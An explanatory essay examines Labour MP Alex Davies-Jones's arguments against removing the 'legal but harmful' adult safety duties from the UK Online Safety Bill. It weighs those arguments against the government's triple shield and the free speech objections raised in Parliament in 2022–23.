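# Alex Davies-Jones's opposition to removing the "legal but harmful" duties from the UK Online Safety Bill

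## The adult safety duties and what replaced them

The Online Safety Bill was a UK government bill to regulate social media platforms, search engines and other services that carry users' posts. It required these companies to act against illegal content and protect children, and it empowered Ofcom, the communications regulator, to fine them up to 10% of annual turnover. The government published a draft in May 2021 and introduced the bill in March 2022. It became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Until late 2022, the bill also included duties towards adults concerning content that was legal but could cause serious harm. In November 2022 the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would remove those duties.

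Alex Davies-Jones, Labour MP for Pontypridd since 2019, opposed the removal as shadow minister for tech and the digital economy. She spoke for Labour's front bench on the bill in the Commons chamber and in committee. Labour has since entered government, and she is now minister for victims, violence against women and girls, and international justice. She first served as victims minister from July 2024 to May 2026 and returned to the post on 22 July 2026, according to the UK Government's page *Alex Davies-Jones MP*.

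### What the duties required

The phrase "legal but harmful", which almost everyone in the dispute used, was never in the bill, as the Conservative former minister Damian Collins pointed out in a committee debate (Hansard, *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)*, 2022). The bill's term was "content that is harmful to adults". Clause 55 defined it, clause 12 required platforms to assess the risk from it, and clause 13 required them to publish and apply terms of service covering it.

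Clauses 12 and 13 applied only to Category 1 services, the platforms on Ofcom's register with the most extensive duties, which in practice meant the largest ones. Small sites with dangerous content were a known gap. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022) records a committee member still asking on 15 December 2022 whether Ofcom could add them to the category.

The definition covered two kinds of content. "Priority content" was content of a kind that the Secretary of State designated in regulations, subject to the approval of both Houses. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, an earlier print in which the definition is clause 54, set the threshold for designation at "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults". Other content that met this threshold was also harmful but "non-designated", and the duties on it were far lighter. The definition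 excluded illegal content, which other clauses covered, and content whose only risk was financial or came from the quality of a product or service.

Harm meant physical or psychological harm. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2022) wrote in *Online Safety Bill and the “harmful but legal” debate*, an analysis for the charitable foundation Carnegie UK, that hurt feelings would not have met this test. No Secretary of State designated any priority content, though the government published an indicative list in July 2022 that included content promoting eating disorders.

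Clause 12 required each Category 1 platform to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, keep it up to date, and do another before any significant change to the service's design or operation. For each kind of priority content, the platform had to estimate separately how likely adult users were to encounter it, taking into account the service's algorithms and how quickly and widely posts could spread. The platform also had to consider how severe the harm might be, whether some groups of users were more exposed, which functions of the service made the problem worse, and how its business model raised or lowered the risk.

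Under clause 13 the platform then had to summarise these findings in its terms of service and explain its response. If it chose to treat a kind of priority content in a particular way, it had to state which of four treatments it would use:

- taking the content down
- restricting users' access to it
- limiting its recommendation or promotion
- recommending or promoting it

The last option looks odd in a safety law, and it shows how little the clause required. Woods and colleagues point out that a government amendment of July 2022 made explicit that platforms could also do nothing. Platforms had to consistently apply any treatment they did state. For non-designated content, their main obligation was to tell Ofcom what kinds they had noticed and how common they were.

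The adult safety duties would have covered legal posts that promote eating disorders, for example, if the Secretary of State had designated that kind of content. A Category 1 platform would then have had to assess how often adults came across such posts, how its recommendation system contributed, and how badly the posts could hurt people. It would have published a summary of the assessment alongside its policy. If the policy was to leave the posts up but keep them out of recommendations, Ofcom could have held the company to that policy across the whole service. A platform that announced it would take no action would also have complied, as long as it had done the assessment and its terms made the position clear.

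Clause 14 of the same bill added user empowerment tools, which an adult could use to reduce the chance of seeing the post or to get a warning about it. The bill therefore already included filters for adults when Donelan took up the idea.

### Objections before November 2022

The argument over these duties began with the draft bill, which contained an earlier version of them in clause 11 (clause 11 of the later bill is a different provision, which protects children). The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in its paper *Online Safety Bill*, placed the draft clause "at the very heart of the threat" to free speech. In December 2021 a Joint Committee of both Houses, chaired by Collins, recommended removing it.

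Collins cited that recommendation a year later in support of the government's change, and he was right that the committee had been unanimous. But the committee had also proposed replacing the duties it wanted removed with a narrower but stronger one. Platforms would have had to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks from a defined list of harms, each tied to an existing area of law or to a recognised ground for limiting speech. The list included abuse based on protected characteristics, disinformation likely to endanger public health, and content promoting eating disorders and self-harm. Ofcom would have issued a mandatory code on how to comply, aimed at the systems that spread such material rather than at individual posts. Under this version, a platform could not have met its duty on the eating disorder post by announcing that it would do nothing.

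The UK Government rejected the proposal in March 2022. Its reply to the committee called the replacement duty a "significant interference with freedom of expression" because it would oblige platforms to remove or minimise lawful material that a newspaper could freely print. Ministers kept their own clause, which only held companies to their published terms, and narrowed it to designated priority content. The government was then defending the adult safety duties as the option that respected free speech, but it dropped them eight months later, also on free speech grounds.

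In July 2022 nine senior Conservatives wrote to Donelan's predecessor, Nadine Dorries, asking her to remove the "legal but harmful" provisions. CARE's *Senior Tories warn over Online Safety Bill* (2022) reported that the signatories included the former Brexit minister Lord Frost and the MPs David Davis, Steve Baker and Sir Graham Brady, and that they warned of "political censorship". They also raised the prospect that a future government, perhaps a Labour one, would use the bill to restrict speech, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Government Scraps Controversial Proposals to Tackle Legal but Harmful Content Online*.

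One critic, Davis, granted in *Does Nadine Dorries understand her Online Safety Bill?* that the bill imposed no "outright, sweeping bans on speech". But free speech groups feared that companies facing large fines might delete lawful posts to be on the safe side. The trade body techUK gave the example of people whose own stories of surviving self-harm might be removed. Others objected to having an official category of harmful lawful speech. According to Brookings' *U.K. government purges “legal but harmful” provisions from its revised Online Safety Bill*, they thought companies could infer from the label alone what ministers wanted to see less of.

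### Donelan's announcement and the triple shield

The government had paused the bill in July 2022, citing the parliamentary timetable. Donelan described the adult safety duties as an "anchor" that had been holding the bill back. The government announced its changes on 28 November, and some coverage misdescribed them. For instance, LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill* opened by reporting that the government had dropped measures to "ban" legal but harmful content, although clauses 12 and 13 would not have banned it.

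Donelan made the full case in a statement to the Commons the next day. *Michelle Donelan – 2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill* (Donelan, 2022) gives three aims: to strengthen protections for children, to protect adults' right to lawful speech, and to give the public more choice and power over their own accounts. She objected to the old duties mainly because she did not think it "morally right to censor speech online that is legal to say in person".

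In their place she offered what the government called the triple shield:

- *Illegal content.* Platforms must remove it, and must proactively prevent users from encountering content that amounts to a listed priority offence. This duty was already in the bill.
- *Terms of service.* Platforms must remove lawful content that their own terms prohibit, and must leave up lawful content that their terms allow.
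- *User empowerment.* Platforms must give adults tools to reduce their exposure to certain kinds of lawful content.

The tools were to cover content related to suicide, content promoting self-harm or eating disorders, and content that is abusive or incites hatred on grounds such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. Category 1 services would still have to let users verify their identity and avoid unverified accounts.

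The triple shield requires much less of the platform for the eating disorder post. The post is lawful, so the duty on illegal content does not cover it. The platform has to take it down if its terms forbid such posts and leave it up if they allow them. An adult who has switched on the relevant tool is less likely to see it. But the platform no longer has to find out how common such posts are among its adult users or how its algorithms spread them, or publish its findings.

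The argument about censorship can obscure the loss of the assessment. Carnegie UK complained that the government gave no reason for removing it, and the complaint has force, since a company can study a risk without deleting posts. The state also continued to name kinds of lawful content that companies must deal with, although the government's announcement claimed that the bill would no longer do this. Brookings called that claim misleading because the list had moved from ministerial regulations into the bill itself, where it determined what the user tools had to cover.

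Donelan also announced several changes to the criminal law, including new offences covering flashing images aimed at people with epilepsy and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Two other changes were more relevant to legal but harmful content, though they are separate from the adult safety duties because they concern the person who sends a message. She dropped the proposed harmful communications offence, which she thought could have criminalised legitimate discussion. She also promised a new offence of sending a communication that encourages serious self-harm, whatever the recipient's age. This offence would bring some previously lawful material within the duty on illegal content.

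The bill kept its protections for children. Clause 11 still required platforms to prevent children from encountering the most harmful designated content, including content that is lawful for adults, if children were likely to use the platform. Under Donelan's additions, the largest platforms would also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments for children, and any platform with a minimum age would have to explain how it enforced that limit.

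### Reactions and the bill's passage

Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died in 2017 at the age of 14 after viewing self-harm content online, called the changes a "watering down" and "very hard to understand". He worried that young people would get around age checks and see the material anyway. He supported making companies publish their risk assessments for children, but feared they would be "marking their own homework". He still wanted the bill passed quickly. Donelan replied that nothing had been removed from the protections for children and that the bill would not allow the content Molly saw.

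The Conservatives were divided. Kemi Badenoch, the trade secretary, had attacked the old duties as legislating "for hurt feelings", while Dorries, who had championed them, said Donelan "does not understand enough about it". Julie Bentley, head of the suicide prevention charity Samaritans, said that more controls for users were no substitute for holding sites to account in law. Some digital rights campaigners objected for other reasons, as in Open Rights Group's *Changes to Online Safety Bill embed power of tech companies*. Labour's shadow culture secretary, Lucy Powell, called the change a "major weakening" of the bill, and Davies-Jones used the same words in committee two weeks later.

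That committee was itself unusual. A bill normally goes through line-by-line examination once, and Sir Roger Gale, who chaired the first sitting, thought that sending parts of this one back was probably a precedent. A Labour member protested that the committee would hear no expert witnesses on so large a change. The main dates were these:

- 5 December 2022: the bill returned to the Commons for Report stage, when the whole House debates and amends a bill, and MPs agreed to send the affected clauses back to a Public Bill Committee (recommittal).
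- 13 and 15 December 2022: the committee met and passed the government's amendments, removing clauses 12, 13 and 55.
- 17 January 2023: the Commons held a second Report stage on the revised text, recorded in Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2023).
- 18 January 2023: the bill went to the Lords. In the explanatory notes from UK Parliament (2023), clause 12 is no longer the adults' risk assessment but the user empowerment duties.
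- 6 September 2023: the Lords gave the bill its third reading, the subject of a briefing in the Local Government Association's *Online Safety Bill, Third Reading, House of Lords* (2023).
- 26 October 2023: the bill received Royal Assent and became the Online Safety Act 2023.

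## Davies-Jones's case for keeping the adult duties, and the free speech reply

The recommitted bill's Public Bill Committee reached clauses 12 and 13 on the morning of 13 December 2022. Paul Scully, the junior culture minister handling the bill, asked the committee to delete them along with the definition in clause 55. Davies-Jones replied for Labour. Without its rhetorical questions, her speech makes roughly this argument:

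1. Lawful content online harms adults as well as children.
2. People do not stop being vulnerable when they turn 18.
3. Without the risk assessments, users and researchers cannot see what dangers a platform poses.
4. Children will suffer too, because platforms will fail to identify some of them and will treat them as adults.
5. Removing the duties is therefore "a major weakening" of the bill.

According to UK Parliament, Davies-Jones told the committee that "none of us" was happy with the term "legal but harmful", but that dropping the clauses meant "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". She called free speech "sacrosanct" and added that people lose it when others pile on them or shout them down.

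Davies-Jones had not always been content with the clauses themselves. In April 2022 she complained that the bill did not spell out which lawful content counted as harmful. She also wanted platforms to have a duty to prevent misogyny from appearing, which clause 13 never imposed. By December she was making the more modest claim that the clauses went "some way" towards making the bill meaningful.

### Harm to adults and the line at 18

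Nobody on the committee seriously disputed that adults come to harm online, and Scully himself spoke of protecting vulnerable adults. The most concrete evidence came from Charlotte Nichols, a Labour MP who is Jewish. She described conspiracy theories that blamed her for putting microchips in people's arms, and said such material had led someone to come to her office with a knife while she and her staff were out. Another member objected that the bill already covered threats, harassment and stalking. Nichols replied, according to Hansard, that the person had sent her no harassing messages beforehand and that harassment law did not cover the material that had radicalised them. Hers is a single case, but it is a clear example of lawful content helping to put an adult in danger.

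Davies-Jones overstated her case when she said the changes would leave suicide and self-harm messages, eating disorder content, disinformation and abuse "untouched". The government's new filtering tools were to cover much of this, though not disinformation, and Donelan had promised to criminalise the encouragement of serious self-harm.

Davies-Jones asked whether Scully thought that all vulnerability disappears at 18. She wanted the same protections for a 17-year-old, an 18-year-old and an 80-year-old. Kirsty Blackman, speaking for the Scottish National Party, added that people do not wake up as somebody else on their 18th birthday. A member who agreed with much of what Blackman said still called this "a poor argument". The member said that people may learn to drive at 17 and that the law has to draw "a line in the sand somewhere".

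This is a good reply to the demand for identical protection, which the old bill never offered either. Platforms had to prevent children from encountering the worst designated content, but only had to tell adults how they would deal with it. Blackman's answer was better than the original argument. She accepted that some things change overnight at 18, but objected to the size of the drop, "from a certain level of protection to nothing". "Nothing" was an overstatement, because adults would still have the rules on illegal content and the new tools, but the duty to assess the risk from lawful content would stop at 18. Nichols gave the example of a suicidal teenager who is waiting for treatment from children's mental health services. At 18 the teenager joins the bottom of the adult waiting list, and the platform no longer has to consider what its lawful content might do to them.

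### Risk assessments and children treated as adults

Davies-Jones had a stronger argument for keeping the risk assessments. She said that deleting them would make it "impossible" for users, researchers and civil society groups to understand the problems on a platform, including how product design contributes to them. Scully offered some transparency in return, as Ofcom would be able to make Category 1 services explain in annual reports how they were complying with the new duties on their terms of service. Such a report can show whether a company enforces its rules without showing how often adults see posts that encourage starvation, or whether the recommendation system keeps supplying them.

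"Impossible" is still too strong, because researchers can study platforms from outside and the old clauses would have given the public only a summary of each assessment. Parliament later restored part of what the committee had removed. Section 14 of the Act requires Category 1 services to assess how likely adults are to encounter the content that the filtering tools cover. This suggests that Davies-Jones had identified a real gap, and that ministers could fill it without bringing back clause 13.

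Her warning about children came from the NSPCC, the child protection charity. If a platform mistakes a child for an adult, the child gets only the protection adults get, so weakening the protection for adults also leaves that child less safe. Earlier that morning, Davies-Jones had told the committee that a third of children had social media accounts with a false age over 18, according to Ofcom's research. The NSPCC also feared that separate rules for adults and children would expose children to adult spaces where offenders could groom them.

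The government's answer was to identify children better. Its amendments that day made explicit that platforms might need to check users' ages to meet their duties to children. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, the chair cites an Ofcom report on the first nine months of the child safety duties, which found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. But misjudged ages are only one possible cause, and the old adult duties would have helped children mistaken for adults only on platforms that chose to act on what they found.

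### The free speech argument and Collins's reply

Scully thought it wrong for the government to define which lawful content is harmful to adults and then require platforms to assess it. He also thought doing so "may encourage companies to remove legal speech". Free speech groups had made the same prediction before November, and it is plausible.

But Scully gave the committee no evidence of how large the effect would be, and his objection in principle was hard to reconcile with the government's new list of lawful content for the filtering tools. When he defended that list in the afternoon, he stressed that the filtering duties "do not require companies to remove legal content", which was also true of clauses 12 and 13.

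Donelan had argued that people should be free to say online what they may lawfully say in person. Scully made the same argument when a member pressed him about Holocaust denial, which is not in itself a crime in the UK. He did not want the law to treat people differently "as soon as they hit a keyboard or a smartphone". Another member replied that a remark to two or three friends in a pub is over by the morning, whereas a post can reach millions. Scully called this a good point but kept to his position.

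The comparison with speech in person is also flawed because the clauses put duties on platforms, not on speakers. Somebody could have made the same lawful remark online under either version of the bill. The versions differed in what the platform had to find out and publish about such remarks.

Damian Collins supported the deletion without accepting the government's main reason for it. He told the committee that the old provisions "were not an infringement on free speech", because they had never required anyone to remove lawful speech. But he thought the law would be clearer without them. Platforms would have to deal with offences that Parliament had written into the bill and follow their own terms of service. If Parliament later wanted them to tackle something else, it could create an offence and add it to the bill's list. Free speech campaigners would no longer have to worry that ministers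 had "a secret list" of other content for platforms to assess.

Both Houses had to approve any designation, so the list could not have been secret. But Collins was right about the confusion. In the same debate, one member claimed that under the old version "we had a Secretary of State telling us what could be said".

If Collins was right that the clauses never required platforms to remove lawful speech, the government could not defend free speech by lifting such a requirement. Blackman had already asked why ministers were worried about a power that Ofcom never had. But on Collins's reading, Davies-Jones also could not say that the clauses would have taken harmful posts down.

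Ofcom had in effect told her this in May 2022, when one of its officials, Richard Wronka, answered her questions in committee. He described the adult provisions as "more a transparency and accountability measure" and expected the rules on illegal content and child protection to deal with the most serious concerns. Scully could still argue that an official list puts indirect pressure on companies, and Davies-Jones could still argue that adults were losing a compulsory assessment and a published policy. These arguments are stronger than the ones about censorship and removal, but much narrower.

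The two MPs returned to the subject at the second Report stage in January 2023. According to UK Parliament's record, Collins said that the offences listed in the bill set minimum safety standards for every platform. Davies-Jones replied that these standards missed covid disinformation, harmful content from state actors, the promotion of self-harm, antisemitism, misogyny and incel culture (the online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships). Collins pointed out that the National Security Bill would cover disinformation from foreign states. Some antisemitic posts also break the law against stirring up racial hatred. But much of the rest was lawful, and Davies-Jones was right that the offences left a "grey area".

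Collins's confidence in the offences also depended on Ofcom enforcing them as he expected. In November 2026 he told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom was not doing so. He said that Parliament had meant platforms to look for illegal content proactively, but that Ofcom had denied in its evidence to the inquiry that they had to. If he is right, the minimum standards he offered Davies-Jones are weaker in practice than either of them assumed.

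### Kanye West and the harmful communications offence

Davies-Jones made her boldest claim for the old duties in the Commons on 5 December 2022. The Labour MP Christian Wakeford cited the rapper Kanye West, who had said "I love Hitler", and asked whether dropping the "legal but harmful" measures would allow such behaviour to continue. Davies-Jones (2022), in *2022 Speech on the Online Safety Bill*, replied that West's remarks were exactly the kind of lawful material at issue, and that it "will now be allowed to proliferate".

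The word "now" is misleading, because the bill was not yet law and its duties had never restrained anyone. Even if clauses 12 and 13 had been in force, they would not have guaranteed the removal of any of West's posts. Ministers would first have had to designate a kind of content that covered his remarks. Their July 2022 list included online abuse and harassment, which might have covered attacks on Jewish people but does not obviously cover praise of Hitler. Twitter would then have had to assess the risk and announce a policy, which could have been to leave the posts up.

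The adult duties would have made Twitter examine how posts like Kanye West's spread and whom they hurt, and apply its stated policy to a celebrity as consistently as to anyone else. The government's replacement kept the consistency requirement. Twitter had suspended West on 2 December, three days before the debate, under its existing rule against inciting violence.

Earlier that day, an MP raised a better example for Davies-Jones's case, telling the minister opening the debate that people avoid illegal language by writing that they want to "harm all globalists" instead of that they want to kill all Jews. The minister replied that the bill would never be "a silver bullet" and that platforms were failing to enforce their own rules, according to Hansard. Removing the adult duties leaves platforms with no duty to assess coded abuse that stays within the law.

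Wakeford's question is also easy to misread because it interrupted Davies-Jones's argument about something else. Davies-Jones was attacking the government's decision to drop the harmful communications offence, which would have applied to senders rather than platforms. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had designed the offence, and a minister had praised its advice in committee less than six months earlier. The government now worried that the offence's threshold of serious distress was too low, and decided not to proceed with it "for now".

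Davies-Jones said that hoax bomb threats, abusive pile-ons and posts telling people to drink bleach to cure covid would spread "without any consequence". This was wrong about bomb hoaxes, which have been a specific crime since the Criminal Law Act 1977. It was also too sweeping about the rest, because several other offences stayed in place:

- The bill kept its false communications offence, as Davies-Jones acknowledged in committee the following week. It applies to people who knowingly send false information in order to cause harm, so it could catch a malicious post about bleach but not a sincere one.
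- The government abandoned its plan to repeal existing offences of sending grossly offensive messages, in the Malicious Communications Act 1988 and the Communications Act 2003.
- Harassment, stalking and incitement to violence remained among the priority offences that platforms had to tackle.

Pile-ons are the hardest of her three cases. Hundreds of people can each send one unpleasant but lawful message, and the recipient may suffer as much as if one sender had committed a crime.

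### The Keyham question

Davies-Jones had already raised the issue with Donelan at culture questions on 1 December 2022, citing the August 2021 shooting in Keyham, a district of Plymouth, in which a gunman killed five people. She asked whether the "abhorrent yet legal extreme content" that she said had led him to kill would still be free to view and share under the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2022).

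Donelan did not answer the question. She replied that "not a single clause in this Bill is actually changing", then mentioned stronger protection for children, the removal of illegal content and the triple shield. She may have meant only the clauses that protected children, since her next words were about them. The claim was wrong about the bill as a whole, because the government was about to delete three clauses.

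Davies-Jones told the committee on 13 December that "we all know that the answer is yes". She was right, in that no duty would have required platforms to remove lawful extremist content. But the answer would also have been yes under the old clauses, because the government's list of priority content did not mention extremism. She called extremism a "long-standing omission" from the bill that same day, when she tried to add it to the filtering list. Keyham therefore does little to support keeping clauses 12 and 13, though it is a strong argument for a tougher law than either version.

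### Regulating how content spreads

Labour's alternative was to regulate how platforms amplify content. Davies-Jones argued that a racist slur that nobody reads or shares does much less harm than one that gains millions of views within hours. She compared "Joe Bloggs in Hackney", an imaginary unknown user who glorifies Hitler, with West saying the same thing to 30 million followers. She reasoned that companies cannot control what people say but can control how their systems spread it. A law aimed at those systems would also interfere less with free speech, because a platform could limit a post's reach without deleting it.

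This is the most promising part of her case, and it partly answers Scully's objection. It is also why losing clause 12 mattered, since that clause required platforms to examine how their algorithms spread harmful content to adults. But clause 13 only gave platforms the option of limiting the promotion of such content, so Labour was asking for more than the clauses it was defending provided.

Her comparison does not quite support her point, because West's followers had chosen to follow him. A platform could stop recommending his posts to strangers and he would still have an enormous audience. To prevent that, it would have to hide his posts from people who had asked to see them, which is much closer to the censorship the government feared.

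Somebody also has to decide which posts to slow down. In the morning, Davies-Jones said Labour thought it most important for the bill to specify the content that is harmful to adults. In the afternoon, she said the bill should focus on amplification "instead of" defining exactly which content is harmful. A law could avoid that decision by slowing everything that spreads very fast, but it would then slow urgent news as well as abuse. Otherwise it needs a definition, which reopens the dispute over who writes it.

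In October 2022, Collins, as minister, had objected to her description of the legislation as a content-moderation bill. "It is a systems Bill", he said, because companies had to show the regulator that they were not recommending or amplifying the harms it listed. That remained true for illegal content after the changes. Platforms could still make lawful content less prominent for adults, but the government did not require them to consider doing so.

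### Labour's policy in government

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and has not restored the adult safety duties. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, October 2026), describes a law that protects all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content as well. Davies-Jones had opposed this division at 18.

Ministers have worked within it. On 17 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, answered a question about online harassment by pointing to the duty to remove illegal content. Westminster Brief's *Online Harassment* (2025) shows that he counted disinformation only where it "amounts to illegal content". He said the government had asked Ofcom to speed up the last phase of the Act and would continue "empowering users against harassment", an answer Donelan could also have given.

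Davies-Jones had answered questions in the Commons the day before, as a justice minister. Westminster Brief's *Online Misogyny* (2025) reports that when asked about victims of online misogyny, she pointed to new criminal offences, including one for taking intimate images without consent, which would carry up to two years in prison. In opposition she had complained about misogyny that was harmful but legal. It would be unfair to read much into the difference, because the question was about the criminal justice system and another department was responsible for online regulation.

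The government's larger plans have concerned children. In September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law to make major technology companies build protections for children into devices. The promise followed talks with Apple and Google about stopping children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. In her statement, in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), she announced no new duties on lawful content seen by adults.

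By November the government was also widening a planned social media ban for under-16s. Coldicutt (2026), in *Why can't the UK make good online safety policy?*, reports that the ban now covers popular services with a "content recommender system" or private messaging. Ministers have therefore taken up Labour's old concern about amplification, but they use it as a reason to keep children off a service. The ban does not require platforms to change what their algorithms recommend to adults.

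## Whether platforms' own rules can protect adults

Without the adult safety duties, adults' protection from lawful but harmful posts would depend largely on what each platform chose to forbid. Scully explained this second part of the triple shield to the committee on the afternoon of 13 December 2022. Davies-Jones thought it was a poor way to protect adults because companies write their own rules and can change them whenever they like.

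### New clauses 3 and 4

The government's new clause 3 lets Category 1 services take down a lawful post, restrict access to it, or suspend or ban its author only if their terms of service allow it. New clause 4 requires a company whose terms say it removes a certain kind of content to run systems that do remove it, and to apply the rule consistently. The terms must be clear and detailed enough for users to know what to expect. Users must also be able to report posts that break the rules and to complain when the company removes their own posts by mistake.

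Scully's main example was the racist abuse of footballers after the Euro 2020 final, which most platforms' rules clearly prohibited. He wanted to stop companies making "empty promises", according to Hansard.

Ofcom would supervise companies' systems rather than their individual decisions. A related amendment made clear that ranking a post lower in people's feeds does not count as restricting access to it, so a platform could make a lawful post hard to come across without breaking new clause 3. Carnegie UK complained that the new duties covered only bans, removals and restrictions, and ignored design changes that might work better.

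Neither clause sets a minimum for what the rules must contain. Scully said companies could choose whatever terms they liked, as long as they met their other legal duties. Earlier in the sitting, a member had asked whether risk assessments and codes of practice would support the new duties, and he answered "Absolutely". He later corrected himself, saying there would be neither, only guidance from Ofcom. That guidance would not tell companies which kinds of content to prohibit. A platform with no rule against health misinformation would therefore comply, as long as it enforced the rules it did have.

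### The incentive to have fewer rules

Davies-Jones objected that a company can drop a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. According to UK Parliament's record, she complained that companies would have "complete freedom to set terms of service for adults", which matches Scully's own account.

She also objected that the new duties would give companies a reason to drop rules. She passed on a concern that platforms would shorten their terms to avoid liability for content they had promised to remove. Blackman had already said that if Twitter had to enforce its ban on abuse against everybody, it might find it easier to delete the ban and promise only to remove illegal content. Another MP later called this a "perverse incentive". Scully replied, "I follow, but I do not agree."

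Companies have an incentive to write fewer rules, because Ofcom can fine a company for failing to enforce a rule it has set but not for failing to set one, so each extra rule carries some legal risk.

But clause 13 had the same flaw, since a company could have complied by stating that it would do nothing. The old bill would only have made this more embarrassing by requiring the company to publish a summary of the risks alongside its policy.

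### Twitter's covid policy

Davies-Jones's main example was Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022. She told the committee that Twitter had stopped enforcing its rules on covid misinformation in late November. Before then, she said, it had suspended at least 11,000 accounts under those rules and operated a five-strike system.

Her figures are right. Twitter reported suspending 11,230 accounts and removing nearly 100,000 posts between January 2020 and September 2022. These totals are worldwide, so the number of British accounts was presumably much smaller. A fifth strike under the policy meant permanent suspension. Twitter stopped enforcing the policy on 23 November.

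Davies-Jones had weaker evidence for her claim that the effect on public health around the world "will likely be tangible". The number of suspensions shows how often Twitter applied the rule, but not how many people believed the false claims or how many the rule protected.

The episode supports her first objection but not her second, because fear of a British regulator had nothing to do with Twitter's decision to drop the policy. The bill was not yet law, and Davies-Jones herself later attributed the decision to Musk's "own personal views".

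Clauses 12 and 13 probably would not have saved Twitter's policy either. The government's July 2022 list of priority content included demonstrably false health claims, but even if ministers had designated these, Twitter could have chosen to leave such posts up. New clause 4 would have stopped Twitter from keeping the policy on its website while ignoring it, but not from deleting it. Twitter posted a notice saying that it no longer enforced the policy, so it was already fairly open about the change. The old duties would also have required an assessment of the consequences.

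Davies-Jones also pointed out that Musk had let Donald Trump back onto Twitter after a poll of users, and that the company had just disbanded its trust and safety council, a group of outside advisers. New clause 3 protects users from arbitrary bans, but neither clause stops a company from relaxing its rules and readmitting people it has banned.

### Advertisers, existing rules and fines

Scully's main answer was that advertisers would punish lax platforms. He could not imagine many mainstream advertisers staying with a company that dropped its rules against racial abuse and misogyny. He also expected users to leave platforms that got it wrong, as they had left Myspace and AOL.

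He was right about Twitter's advertisers. In July 2023 Musk said that the company's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, but he did not restore the covid policy. Losing money does not always make a company change its policies, especially if its owner is very rich and has strong opinions. Advertisers' interests also differ from users'. An advertiser may worry a lot about appearing beside racist abuse and much less about a post encouraging self-harm that never appears near its adverts.

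Users cannot always leave a platform. Blackman said that two of the communities she relied on for support existed only on Facebook. She added that if market forces worked as ministers hoped, nobody would use sites such as 4chan and Kiwi Farms, which are notorious for abuse.

Scully and Collins also argued that the large platforms' rules already went further than the law would. Scully said that most of them set "a higher bar" than the original bill. This was probably true in December 2022, but the original bill was easy to exceed because it did not require platforms to forbid any lawful content for adults. The argument also did not address Davies-Jones's concern about what would happen when a company weakened its rules.

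The government's best argument was that the real problem had been platforms' failure to enforce their own terms. Parallel Parliament (2022) records Scully telling the committee that content which broke a company's terms "will have to be removed". A company that failed to enforce its terms would risk a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever was higher.

Clause 13's consistency requirement covered only a company's policies on designated priority content. Its replacement, new clause 4, was stronger in this respect because it covered a much wider range of rules on removing content and banning users. Davies-Jones called the new duty "important but somewhat misguided". She was right that it did nothing about missing rules, and heavier fines also give platforms more reason to have fewer rules. But the new duty could help people more than the old one if they are suffering abuse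 that a platform already prohibits.

### The Open Rights Group's objection

Some free speech campaigners also disliked the new arrangement. Open Rights Group had expected the old duties to make companies remove too much lawful content, but it called the replacement "equally worrying". Platforms could still restrict whatever they liked, as long as they told users first. Users could complain that a company had broken its contract with them, but not that it had violated their right to free expression. Monica Horten, the group's policy manager for freedom of expression, said the change created "an environment of sanctions rather than rights and freedoms".

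The government strengthened a separate duty in committee, which would require platforms to have "particular regard" to free expression when choosing their safety measures. The change does not give users a right to have a lawful post restored if the platform's terms forbid it.

Davies-Jones feared that companies would prohibit too little, while Open Rights Group feared that they would prohibit too much. New clauses 3 and 4 would allow either. Scully's clauses are also hard to reconcile with his view that the government should not decide which lawful speech is harmful, because company executives would make that decision and a state regulator would enforce it.

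### Labour's minimum standards

Labour tried to close the gap at the second Report stage on 17 January 2023. Its amendment was also called new clause 4, but it had nothing to do with the government clause of that number. The text is in Hansard's *Gender Recognition Reform (Scotland) Bill* (2023), a record that takes its title from an earlier debate that day. The clause had four main parts:

- Ofcom could set minimum standards for terms of service, as far as they related to certain duties in the bill.
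- If a company's terms fell short, Ofcom could direct it to change them.
- Ofcom would review companies' terms at least once a year, including any changes that might affect how they met their duties.
- Ofcom would report to Parliament, for the first time within a year of the Act being passed.

Three further new clauses would have brought back the adult safety duties, now covering harm to "adults and society".

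Davies-Jones told the House that platforms could otherwise "set whatever terms and conditions they want and change them at will", and cited the Twitter case as proof. She said Ofcom needed "real teeth" to stop platforms "choosing their own terms of service". When an MP described an 11-year-old girl groomed on Spotify, Davies-Jones said this was why the bill needed such protections. But grooming is a crime, so the duties on illegal content would apply whatever Spotify's terms said.

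Labour's clauses were also less clear than her speech. One listed the ways a platform could treat harmful content, including allowing it without taking any action. It is hard to see how Ofcom could then have insisted on a ban. It might only have been able to require clearer or more complete terms. If it could have required bans, it would have been ordering companies to remove lawful speech, as critics had wrongly claimed it would under the old clause 13.

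In the same speech, while discussing criminal sanctions for technology executives, Davies-Jones said that the government had "gutted much of the Bill before Christmas" and argued that this left less for the sanctions to enforce. "Gutted" fairly describes what happened to the bill's duties on lawful content seen by adults, but not the bill as a whole, which kept its duties on illegal content and on children. Davies-Jones confirmed that Labour would vote for the bill at third reading because further delay would allow more harm.

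Scully rejected the whole package, repeating that the old duties gave companies an incentive to censor lawful content. Parallel Parliament (2023) records Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party saying that his party was inclined to support new clause 4. The Commons defeated the clause by 310 votes to 242.

Members of the House of Lords revived the idea. Carnegie UK's *OSB Harms to Adults Amendments Briefing Note* (2023) lists an amendment from Lord Stevenson that would have set minimum standards for platforms' terms of service on the kinds of content the filtering tools cover. The Bishop of Oxford proposed risk assessments for both the tools and the terms. The final Act requires an assessment for the tools but sets no minimum standards for terms covering adults.

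### The Act and the Category 1 register

The government's two clauses became sections 71 and 72 of the Online Safety Act 2023. They apply only to Category 1 services, and a service does not count as Category 1 until Ofcom puts it on the register.

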